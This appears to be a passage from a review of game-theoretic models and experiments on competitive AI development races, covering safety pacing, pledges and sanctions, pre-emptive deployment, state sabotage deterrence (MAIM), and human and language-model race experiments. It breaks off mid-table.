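*Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines in more detail the effect of delay in discovering hidden development. In this model, two companies earn profits from their AI while a safety standard rises at a steady rate. If the more capable company gets ahead of the standard, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. At low risk, mutual racing is more profitable for both than pacing, a deadlock in which the threat of a race deters nobody. At intermediate risk, that threat can sustain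 pacing, but only if rivals discover hidden development soon enough. At high risk, it can sustain pacing however long discovery takes. In the intermediate range, the longest tolerable delay is very sensitive to the level of risk. With one set of profit parameters from the paper and a constant disaster risk, the formula implies that raising the risk from 0.6 to 0.9 per unit of time lengthens this delay about sevenfold.

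Patience favours pacing in this model too, partly because the danger grows as capability gets further ahead of safety. A patient company therefore gives more weight to the later, most dangerous part of the race. The simple formula leaves out this growth in danger.

Delay also makes it harder to reward restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that can each stop racing permanently, but each learns that the other has stopped only after a lag. Any delay in the rival's response hurts the firm that stops first, and in one equilibrium both firms race forever.

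Misread signals can end restraint even if nobody has cheated. Suppose each company has a 5% chance per round of wrongly appearing to have raced. Under permanent retaliation, restraint has a 36% chance of surviving ten rounds between two companies and an 8% chance among five. Under tit-for-tat, a single misreading sets off alternating retaliation that lasts until another error interrupts it. Companies can avoid this by waiting for a second offence before they respond, but that lets each of them race for one round without retaliation.

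New entrants make restraint harder to sustain if they stay outside the agreement. In the public-goods game with *r* = 1.5, five companies can sustain restraint at δ = 0.58. If a sixth company enters and races, the five need a δ of 0.75. With two outsiders, they need 0.92. With three, the five earn less by holding back together than they would if everyone raced, so they can't sustain restraint however patient they are. Successful restraint may also attract entrants, since a newcomer benefits from it without having to hold back.

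Restraint is easier to sustain when stakes rise steadily, because future payoffs matter more. If every payoff grows by 20% a round, a company with δ = 0.5 behaves as if its δ were 0.6. But a single round with unusually high stakes can break restraint. At δ = 0.6, a company that races loses 1.5 in later payoffs, so restraint fails in a round where racing gains it 2 instead of the usual 1. If companies see such a round coming, restraint may fail earlier, because they have less future cooperation to lose. The threat of retaliation is therefore less likely to prevent racing if one breakthrough will settle the AI race than if the stakes grow steadily.

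### An evolutionary model of the race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, combine a decisive prize with repeated choices about safety. In each round, every company either takes precautions or skips them. The model has seven parameters:

- *W* is the number of development steps needed to win.
- *B* is the prize for finishing first, which companies share if they finish together.
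- *b* is the market income in each round, which companies divide in proportion to their speed.
- *s* is the speed of a company that skips precautions. A safe company moves at speed 1.
- *c* is the cost of precautions per round.
- *p* is the chance that a company loses everything in a disaster if it always skips precautions. Skipping them half the time halves the chance.
- *q* is the chance per round that others detect a company's unsafe conduct, which costs it that round's income.

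Let *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, with no detection. In a single round, two safe companies get 1 each and two unsafe companies get 2 each. If only one skips precautions, it gets 2.4 and the safe company gets 0.6. Without disasters and the final prize, this is a deadlock, so any social dilemma has to come from the risk of disaster.

Companies in the model tend to copy strategies that have earned others more, and occasionally try one at random, rather than working out which is best. A company can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means it starts with precautions and then copies its rival's last move. In a large population, one strategy tends to displace another if it earns more on average against an even mix of the two.

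**Short races.** Suppose the prize is much larger than the income earned along the way. Two companies that are both safe or both unsafe get half the prize each, while an unsafe company gets all of it against a safe rival. An unsafe company also finishes *s* times sooner, which multiplies its winnings per round by *s*, but it loses them with probability *p*. Unsafe play therefore spreads if *p* < 1 − 1/(3*s*), while the group does better if all companies are safe when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. At *s* = 1.5, unsafe play spreads even though safety is better for the group when *p* is between 33% and 78%.

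| Disaster risk (*s* = 1.5) | What spreads | What earns the companies more | Name of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe play | Unsafe play | Innovation |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe play | Safe play | Dilemma |
| Above 78% | Safe play | Safe play | Compliance |

Conditional safety doesn't change these thresholds. An unsafe rival gains half a step in the first round, and a company that then copies it can match its speed but never catch up, so retaliation comes too late to affect who wins. Detection also has little effect, because a company caught being unsafe loses only a round's income, which is small compared with the prize.

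**Long races.** If the prize is so distant that income along the way matters more, retaliation works, because a company that copies an unsafe rival regains its market share. With the same numbers and no detection, conditional safety spreads once *p* is above 25%. But as long as *p* is below 50%, the companies would earn more if they all skipped precautions. Han and colleagues therefore conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking when *p* is between 25% and 50%. Detection hardly matters in a short race but has a large effect in a long one. If others catch half of all unsafe rounds, safe play spreads even when there is no risk of disaster, although the companies would earn more without precautions as long as *p* is below 33%.

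Part of the gap between 25% and 50% comes from the odd assumption that only the winner faces the disaster. A conditionally safe company that copies an unsafe rival finishes just behind it, so it shares the market but not the danger. In an extension where a disaster wipes out both companies' earnings, conditional safety spreads only above 50%, the same point at which it starts to benefit them both. In short races, sharing the disaster makes almost no difference, because a safe company that has lost the prize has little earnings for a disaster to wipe out.

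In this model, regulation does harm when it suppresses unsafe play that would have raised the competing companies' average earnings despite the risk. The model leaves out harm to customers and bystanders, and a disaster can at most cancel what the companies have earned. By this standard, the 15% risk of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assumed would fall in the innovation zone. If a disaster also did outsiders harm equal to nine times the value of the prize, the same calculation would put the lower threshold at about 3% instead of 33%, and a 15% risk would be well inside the dilemma zone. The warning about over-regulation therefore applies much better to ordinary product failures than to catastrophes.

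**More than two companies.** Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, restate the payoff rule for *N* companies without detection. If *k* of them take precautions, then in each round

- a safe company gets *b*/(*k* + *s*(*N* − *k*)) − *c*, and
- an unsafe company gets *sb*/(*k* + *s*(*N* − *k*)).

Each company's share of the market is its speed divided by the total speed of all the companies. With five companies and the same numbers as before, each gets −0.2 if all are safe and 0.8 if all are unsafe. If only one company skips precautions, it gets 1.09 and the other four get −0.27 each. Safe companies lose money in every round because each pays the full cost of safety out of a smaller share of the market, so only the prize and the fear of disaster can justify taking precautions.

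In a short race with *N* companies, the lower threshold stays at 1 − 1/*s*. The upper one becomes 1 − 1/(*NHs*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. At *s* = 1.5, the upper threshold rises from 78% for two companies to 88% for three, 94% for five and 98% for ten. With five companies, the dilemma covers disaster risks from 33% to 94%. The upper threshold rises because a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe company, and one is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones.

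These results depend on how companies respond to one another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a laboratory version of the two-player race, which suggests that people do react to a rival's last move.

### Sanctions, pledges and unequal competitors

Copying an unsafe rival fails in a short race, so later versions of the model let safe companies affect their rivals' speed. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) add companies that slow themselves somewhat in order to slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. This sanction targets only the offender, whereas a return to racing in the public-goods game affects every company. It reduces unsafe play in the dilemma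 zone even if it slows the punisher as much as the offender. If it brings both to a standstill, safe play gains the advantage across the whole zone. But sanctions that slow the offender a lot and the punisher only a little also suppress unsafe play in the innovation zone.

Companies can also reward safe rivals by sharing knowledge or staff to speed them up. Rewards help only if the receiver gains more speed than the giver loses. With *s* = 1.5, a reward that adds 3 to the receiver's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's lowers the risk at which rewarding companies can compete with unsafe ones from 78% to 44%. Companies that accept rewards without giving any always do better than those that give them, so generous companies remain rare, but they still help safe play spread and don't interfere with low-risk races. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology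 is, and sanctions when the danger is clearly high.

A regulator that punishes only broken promises doesn't have to judge how dangerous a race is. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model two companies that can pledge to take precautions before their race begins. Either a rival or an outside institution then slows down a company that breaks its pledge. A company that refuses to pledge can skip precautions without penalty, but companies willing to pledge also skip precautions when racing against it, so it doesn't get the first-round head start that defeats ordinary retaliation. In low-risk races, companies that refuse to pledge come to dominate. At intermediate risk, companies that pledge and punish take over, and at high risk, companies take precautions without any pledge.

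The pledges depend on effective punishment. If punishing sets the punisher back too much for the effect it has, some companies make the pledge and break it. The model also assumes that a broken pledge is detected, and it covers only agreements between two companies. An agreement among five companies would have to deal with outsiders who keep racing, the same problem that arose in the public-goods game.

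*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that weak regulation can also do harm, whereas the harm in Han's model comes from over-regulation. In this model, one company builds a general-purpose system and another adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety requirement on the second company alone can make the final product less safe, because the first company leaves more of the safety work to the second. Stronger, well-placed requirements can improve safety and leave both companies better off.

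In all of Han's models described so far, any company can meet any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) place the companies in networks where each competes only with its neighbours. A regular grid, in which every company has the same number of rivals, changes almost nothing. In networks where a few companies have many rivals and most have few, unsafe play becomes much rarer in both short and long races. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected companies.

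This result concerns unequal connections rather than unequal capability, and it comes from simulated populations of 100 to about 1,000 companies. It may apply to the many firms that build products with AI. Frontier AI companies are few and nearly all compete directly with one another, so the original model, in which any company can compete with any other, describes them better.

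## Models of pre-emption, sabotage and shared catastrophe

In the models described so far, competitors choose how fast or how carefully to develop AI. Competitors can also deploy an unfinished system before a rival does, or attack the rival's project. Both options are most tempting when the first to succeed gets nearly everything.

### The suicide region

Economists usually find that waiting is valuable when an investment is risky and irreversible. A firm that waits learns more about whether the project will fail and can still invest later. If a rival invests first and fails, the waiting firm avoids the same loss.

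Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that waiting loses this value in a race to AGI. The first to deploy takes the prize, and a failure harms everyone, so a player that holds back can lose the race without escaping the disaster. In Tan's model, two players can each deploy an AGI worth *V* at a cost of *I*. It is safe with probability π, which rises with time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, both players lose *D*. When the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

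- π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* for the player that deploys first, and
- −(1 − π)*D* for the other.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so the advantage of going first is π*V* − *I*, whatever the size of *D*. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Let *V* = 25, *I* = 10, *D* = 100 and π = 80%. The first to deploy expects −10 and the other −20. A developer with no rival would not deploy, since doing nothing is worth 0. But a developer that is sure its rival is about to deploy would rather go first, since −10 is better than −20. Tan's "suicide region" is the range in which deployment has a negative expected value but is still better than letting the rival go first.

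The table shows when deployment first breaks even, assuming that safety after *t* years of research is 1 − e^(−0.2*t*) and the other numbers stay fixed. The social planner is an imaginary decision-maker who maximises the two players' combined payoff.

| Who decides | *D* = 100 | *D* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Player that expects its rival to deploy otherwise | 40% safe, after 2.6 years | 40% safe, after 2.6 years |
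| Developer with no rival | 88% safe, after 10.6 years | 93% safe, after 13.5 years |
| Social planner | 93% safe, after 13.5 years | 96% safe, after 16.7 years |

The planner waits longest because it counts the catastrophe twice, once for each player. Even this double count understates a global disaster, which would also harm everyone outside the two competing states. Doubling *D* delays the planner and the lone developer but doesn't change the pre-emptive date, when the chance of catastrophe is 60%. Tan concludes that greater danger widens the suicide region without deterring the race.

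This conclusion comes from comparing going first with going second, and leaves out the possibility that both players wait. At 80% safety, both get 0 if they both wait. If both rush and each is equally likely to be first, each expects −15. This is an assurance game, in which a player should wait if it is at least 33% confident that its rival will. Doubling *D* lowers the required confidence to 14%, so a larger catastrophe does make restraint easier at that moment.

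In RAND's 2025 model, enough danger makes mutual restraint stable, but the players choose before the race begins. Tan would reply that the race is already under way, and takes the rival's acceleration as given. A better reason to doubt that waiting will last is that, after 10.6 years, deploying is the better choice even against a patient rival, and the player that goes second then gets −12. A player that expects its rival to deploy at that point would rather deploy slightly earlier. The rival can foresee this and go earlier still, and the same reasoning repeats until the deployment date has moved back to 2.6 years, much as restraint unravels in a repeated game with a known last round. Fear of catastrophe can therefore hold two players back for a while, but they also need some understanding about what happens once the technology is safe enough to use.

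One such understanding is to share the prize. If the loser is sure of 30% of it, the winner's extra 40% is worth at most 10 in this example, which only covers the cost of deployment, so nobody gains by rushing. Tan also considers requiring each side to post money in advance and forfeit it if it deploys an uncertified system. To match the planner's choice, the penalty would have to be twice *D*, which Tan admits is impossible for a global catastrophe, though a smaller sum would still delay deployment. Two sovereign states would also need a third party able to hold their money and enforce the forfeit.

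The catastrophe term no longer cancels when a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it believes its system is 80% safe and its rival's is 70% safe, letting the rival go first adds 10 percentage points to the risk of losing 100. The advantage of going first doubles from 10 to 20, and it grows with *D*. Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to Amodei, Musk and Altman, who cannot all be right about being the safest. Tan also doubts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, would slow the race, because those who trust themselves most might speed up.

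### Why verification may fail near the end

Tan expects verification to calm the early part of a race. If inspectors confirm that a rival is years away from a deployable system, the leader can ignore that rival and wait until deployment is worthwhile. Late in the race, however, a trailing state that learns from inspections that it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan therefore wants verification combined with prize-sharing.

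Tan argues this in words, and the model's payoffs only partly support it. Suppose the leader's system is 88% safe and the other state's is 60% safe. The second state's expected payoff is −35 if it deploys first and −12 if it lets the leader win, because the leader is much less likely to cause a catastrophe. It would rush only if being beaten by a safe rival lowered its payoff by more than about 26 in addition to the lost prize, which is roughly as much as winning is worth. A last-minute sprint therefore requires a strong fear of defeat as well as good information.

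### Sabotage between two states

A state that is about to lose can also sabotage its rival's project. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, models the United States and China. In the simplest version, the two countries play a prisoner's dilemma once. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

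A country may give up growth to hurt a rival because it cares about its relative position. Suppose each country grows by 4 if nobody interferes, and sabotage lowers the attacker's growth by 1 and the target's by 3. If both attack, neither grows. Countries that care only about their own growth have no reason to sabotage each other. But if each subtracts ψ times its rival's growth from its own, as in the model by Catalini and colleagues, sabotage is worthwhile once ψ exceeds one third. When ψ is between one third and 1, both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual sabotage, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 1, they prefer mutual sabotage, and the game is a deadlock.

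Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play can sustain restraint in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but here a weapon that could end the contest would weaken the threat of retaliation.

Only the last version is more hopeful. In it, risks from misuse, misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and proliferation build up over time, which could give both countries a reason to cooperate on stopping the spread of the technology. In Tan's model, by contrast, shared danger drops out of the calculation. The two results are compatible if a country's own restraint reduces the accumulating risk, because a player that waits in Tan's model doesn't make its rival's system any safer.

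### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The threat of sabotage might also prevent a race. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state to disable any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance, by corrupting its training runs, launching cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to seek dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

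States have sabotaged weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. According to the paper, MAIM is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can damage it.

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that critics make too much of the comparison. MAIM works by pre-emption, so it doesn't require weapons that survive a first strike, and it can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

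Applied to Tan's example, MAIM gives a player another response when its rival is about to deploy. At 80% safety, rushing was worth −15 and going second −20. If sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping the rival, the saboteur's expected payoff is −4, before subtracting any harm from escalation. If a war would be as bad as the catastrophe, sabotage is better than rushing as long as its risk of causing a war is below 11%.

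Critics doubt that the risk would be that low. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders might think a Chinese threat is a bluff. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence.

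Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing from the leading states. Agreed steps of escalation and regular talks would at least make the response more predictable. This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does less to show that a government would carry out the threat.

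Rehman and colleagues also question whether a credible threat would deter anyone, since a state that stops its project loses about as much as it would to sabotage. Suppose a bid for dominance costs 10, is worth 100 if it succeeds, and has an 80% chance of being stopped. Its expected net gain is still 10, so the state goes ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the bid, because the state has to spend heavily on defences to protect its project and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. In the example, spending a further 15 on defences would make the bid unprofitable, unless the defences also made sabotage less likely to work.

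Limited visibility is another weak point in deterrence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold argues that states may not see how far a rival has got, and that a sudden advance could catch them unprepared. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might spread training over many sites or hide it underground, and outsiders may misjudge a system's abilities even when they can see the data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja think concealment is difficult for now because frontier development needs billions of dollars of hardware in large, hot buildings, and because most laboratories are poorly secured against capable states.

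*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence because it slows both sides, but warns that it may not last, since projects may become resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. MAIM's supporters therefore ask states not to harden their projects too much. Each state would presumably like its own project protected and its rival's exposed, so staying vulnerable is a form of restraint that needs verification.

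States must also decide when to attack. Nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney see no obvious point at which China should say that the United States has gone too far. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also calls the red lines unclear, and adds that they are impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs without people, as a red line. They also argue that vague red lines can deter, since the United States has never said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response, yet no state has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

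The power grid is an easier case, however, because everyone would notice a blackout, while a laboratory can hand over its research to machines gradually and out of sight. States may also have little time to respond. The critic David Abecassis suggests that recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, and that if it is faster, states could agree on earlier red lines. Their case is strongest where MAIM is combined with inspections, but it then begins to resemble an arms-control agreement with sabotage as the penalty.

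### How much does the winner take?

Tan's results are most sensitive to the assumption that the winner takes everything. In the example, if the loser keeps 20% of the prize, pre-emption comes later, at 67% safety instead of 40%, and if it keeps 30%, there is no incentive to rush. MAIM also depends on this assumption, because a state would hardly risk war to prevent a lead that will soon disappear.

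The best modelling evidence is mixed on whether an early AI lead lasts. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulates two competing economies under thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some runs, technology spreads and the follower catches up. In others, the leader's better AI brings wider use, more data and more money to invest, and even a modest early lead grows into lasting dominance. This can happen without AI that rapidly improves itself. Sytsma also finds that a follower gains much more from acting while the gap is small, which gives it a reason to act before it knows whether the lead would have faded. The simulations cover economic dominance and assume that the AI stays under control, so they provide little evidence about military conquest or catastrophe.

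Wildeford and Delaney give practical reasons to doubt that an AI lead would be decisive. China stayed only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025, spies could probably steal a leading model, and a country might keep its nuclear deterrent even after losing the AI race. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI does the research. The record since 2022 cannot settle this disagreement, because they are describing a possible change from that pattern.

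Governments may act on the belief that AGI gives a first-mover advantage, whether or not it is true. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to AGI. Those who held this belief wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

### Is losing worse than catastrophe?

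An article from the Lowy Institute presents the suicide region to policy readers and says that states will race because they regard certain defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. Defeat is less severe in Tan's equations, where the loser only misses the prize. If defeat by a safe rival also meant a loss of 25, equal to the value of winning, going first would become worthwhile at 20% safety instead of 40%.

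There is little evidence on how leaders weigh strategic defeat against catastrophe from misaligned AI. Catalini and colleagues suggest that defeat feels immediate while misalignment lies in the future, but this is an assumption about psychology. Tan points out that the United States and China sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. This does not show how their leaders weighed the two risks, because leaders who disbelieved the experts or simply wanted to win would also have sped up.

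Governments can also reduce the harm from losing the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prepare for a rival's AI-enabled weapons and to make its own AI industry more resilient, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. A country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to deploy an unsafe system or bomb a data centre, and it can prepare without its rival's agreement.

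## Experimental races played by people and by language models

Formal models derive competitors' choices from assumed payoffs. An experimenter can instead set the payoffs, pay people accordingly and watch what they choose. The players are usually students or online volunteers competing for a few pounds or euros, but unlike the competitors in a model, they can act in ways the game's designer didn't expect.

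### A two-player race for money

Fernández Domingos and Han turned Han's evolutionary model of the race into an online game and published the results in July 2026. Each participant ran a company against one other person and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. As in the earlier example from Han's model, each company earned 1 point in a round if both played Safe and 2 if both played Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe company earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race had nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

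Playing Unsafe exposed the winner to a possible setback after the race that would wipe out all its points, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the participant's group. Tied companies each faced this risk, but a losing company kept its points however it had played.

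The table works through a race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 60%.

| How A plays | How B plays | A's expected points | B's expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 27 | 27 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 49 | 5 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 103 | 9 |
| Unsafe in round 1, then Safe | Copies A's last move, starting with Safe | 56 | 56 |

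Two safe companies each earn 9 points during the race and 50 from the shared prize. Two unsafe companies would each have 68 points, but each has a 60% chance of losing everything. A company that plays Unsafe once against a safe rival finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. It collects 110.4 points and has a 6.7% chance of losing them, because it played Unsafe in one round out of nine.

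Each company is therefore tempted to be slightly less careful than its rival, rather than reckless. A company that always played Unsafe against a safe rival would do worse than if both played Safe. If a company plays Unsafe once early on, its rival can catch up and remove the gain by copying the move, as the last row of the table shows, but the rival has no chance to copy an Unsafe move made in the final round.

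In this game, one player's setback never harms the other, unlike a catastrophe that strikes everyone. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player can even do better by losing. A company that copies a rival that always chooses the unsafe option finishes half a step behind with 16.6 points and no risk, while the winner's expected score is only 11.8. The experiment can show how people trade their own safety for speed, but not whether they would hold back to spare others or race because a rival had already exposed them to the same disaster.

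### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not fit their predictions to the results. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict how often they played Unsafe. To measure this willingness, they had each participant choose one of six coin-flip gambles before the race, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70.

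The results supported neither hypothesis. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, 56% of choices were Unsafe at both levels of risk, and the choice of gamble did not predict anything about the race.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after they saw that many participants opened with Unsafe and then responded to their rival. This group played Unsafe 64% of the time. In a simple comparison, the difference from the other groups was barely statistically significant. But 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the groups differed in more than their level of risk. The difference in Unsafe play was no longer significant in an analysis that adjusted for participants' characteristics and for the influence of partners on each other.

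### What the exploratory analysis found

The experiment's better-known findings come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing these results. They are therefore exploratory, and better treated as hypotheses for the next experiment than as tests of a theory.

The clearest pattern is that people followed their rival. For a participant who had just played Safe in a fairly level race, the odds of playing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered statistical model, which gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, estimates a smaller increase in the odds of about a third, which just misses statistical significance. This estimate may be too low, because a pair's general level of Unsafe play could itself result from the two strangers imitating each other early on.

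The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe play is weaker, although the paper's title makes that claim. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is statistically significant only if the analysis includes the participant's first move. After a participant had played Unsafe, a larger lead went with slightly higher odds of playing Unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that ignores these differences, people who were ahead played Unsafe a little more often, perhaps because Unsafe moves had put them ahead.

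People who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to play it later. They may have had a lasting tendency to play Unsafe, rather than being influenced by their first move. Together, these factors leave most of the variation between decisions unexplained.

The experiment also tests how well an evolutionary model predicts human behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han adapted Han's model to their game by adding a strategy that starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival. In their main version, where successful strategies spread quickly, the share of Unsafe play is 99% at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People's behaviour hardly changed over the same range. The model comes close to the data only if payoffs have much less influence on which strategies spread and players try strategies at random more often. The sharp thresholds in the evolutionary models therefore poorly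 predict how strongly people respond to danger.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Pham and colleagues had language models play the race. They first tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, could follow the game, because a model can produce plausible moves without understanding their consequences. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, updated that state after a new round 22% of the time, and calculated expected payoffs 17% of the time.

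Its choices also depended on how Pham and colleagues presented the game. When they showed it the immediate consequences of each move, its Unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, although the margins of error overlap. In another test, they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and described the same game through several stories. The choice of story changed Unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points when P meant Safe but had no effect when Q did, although a player that understood the game would have ignored the letters.

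Pham and colleagues did not run the full comprehension test on the seven other models whose play they compared with people's. Those models may have understood the race much better than Qwen did. The table covers six of the seven. Its last column shows how much the rival's previous move contributed to a statistical prediction of the player's next move.

| Player | Unsafe play in the first five rounds | Weight of the rival's last move |
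|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Not meaningful |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did but responded little to its rival. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its rival much as people did but played Unsafe far less often. A similar average rate of Unsafe play is therefore weak evidence that a model behaves like a person.

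Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at high risk. This resembles the pattern with the best joint payoff, since two companies earn more by both playing Unsafe than by both playing safe when the maximum risk is 10% (61 points against 59), but not when it is 60% or 90%. Both companies in each race were copies of the same model, which may make coordination easier than it would be between rivals. It is unclear whether either copy responded to the other's last move, because the level of risk already determined what both did.

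People also varied more in how they played than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds of each race into eleven common patterns of play, and human participants showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed two.

Instructions about character affected the models much more than measured character affected people. Pham and colleagues told five of the seven models how willing their company's chief was to take risks, on a six-level scale. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Anyone using language models to simulate the board of an AI company could therefore get very different results by changing a sentence in the prompt.

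Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five companies, each played by a copy of the same model, using Han's payoff rule for larger groups.

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors. One reason may be that GPT-5.4-nano already played Unsafe so often with three companies that its rate had little room to rise. GPT-5-nano's play did change, but each combination of model, group size and risk level was run in only ten races. Adding a company also changes the payoffs in every round and makes the prompt longer, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of group size. These results neither support nor refute the prediction of Han's model that having more companies widens the range of risks at which they race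 even though it is against their joint interest.

The effect of being behind is also easy to misread in the races with more companies. Without any instruction about character, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 33% of decisions when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When Pham and colleagues told it that its chief liked risk, it instead played Unsafe more often when it was leading. A copy that plays Unsafe more often is more likely to be leading, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that leading made it reckless.

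### Groups that face a shared disaster

Another family of experiments more closely resembles a catastrophe that strikes everyone. The players must pay to prevent a loss to the whole group rather than compete for a prize, and each would like the others to pay.

Milinski and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2008, with climate change in mind. Six players receive €40 each and can pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, they keep what they have left. If it doesn't, they lose their remaining money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the 90% version, reports that most of the original groups missed the target. Only about half of the groups facing a 90% risk reached it.

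The failures at 10% make sense, because a player who pays nothing expects to keep €36, while one who pays an equal share keeps €20. At 90%, a player expects to keep only €4 if nobody pays. Everyone is then better off if all pay their share, and nobody gains by stopping if that would make the group miss the target. This resembles an assurance game, yet half the groups still failed. The players had a shared reason to cooperate, but they still didn't know how much each would pay or whether the others would pay at all.

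#### What communication changed

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, tested whether promises would help. They gave 240 students a version of Milinski's game with a 50% chance of loss. In some groups, players could make two non-binding announcements during the game of how much they intended to pay. In other groups, a computer made half the players pay heavily in the first three rounds while the rest paid nothing, so "poor" players started the fourth round with €28 and "rich" ones with €40.

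| Groups of six | Reached the target without pledges | Reached the target with pledges |
|---|---|---|
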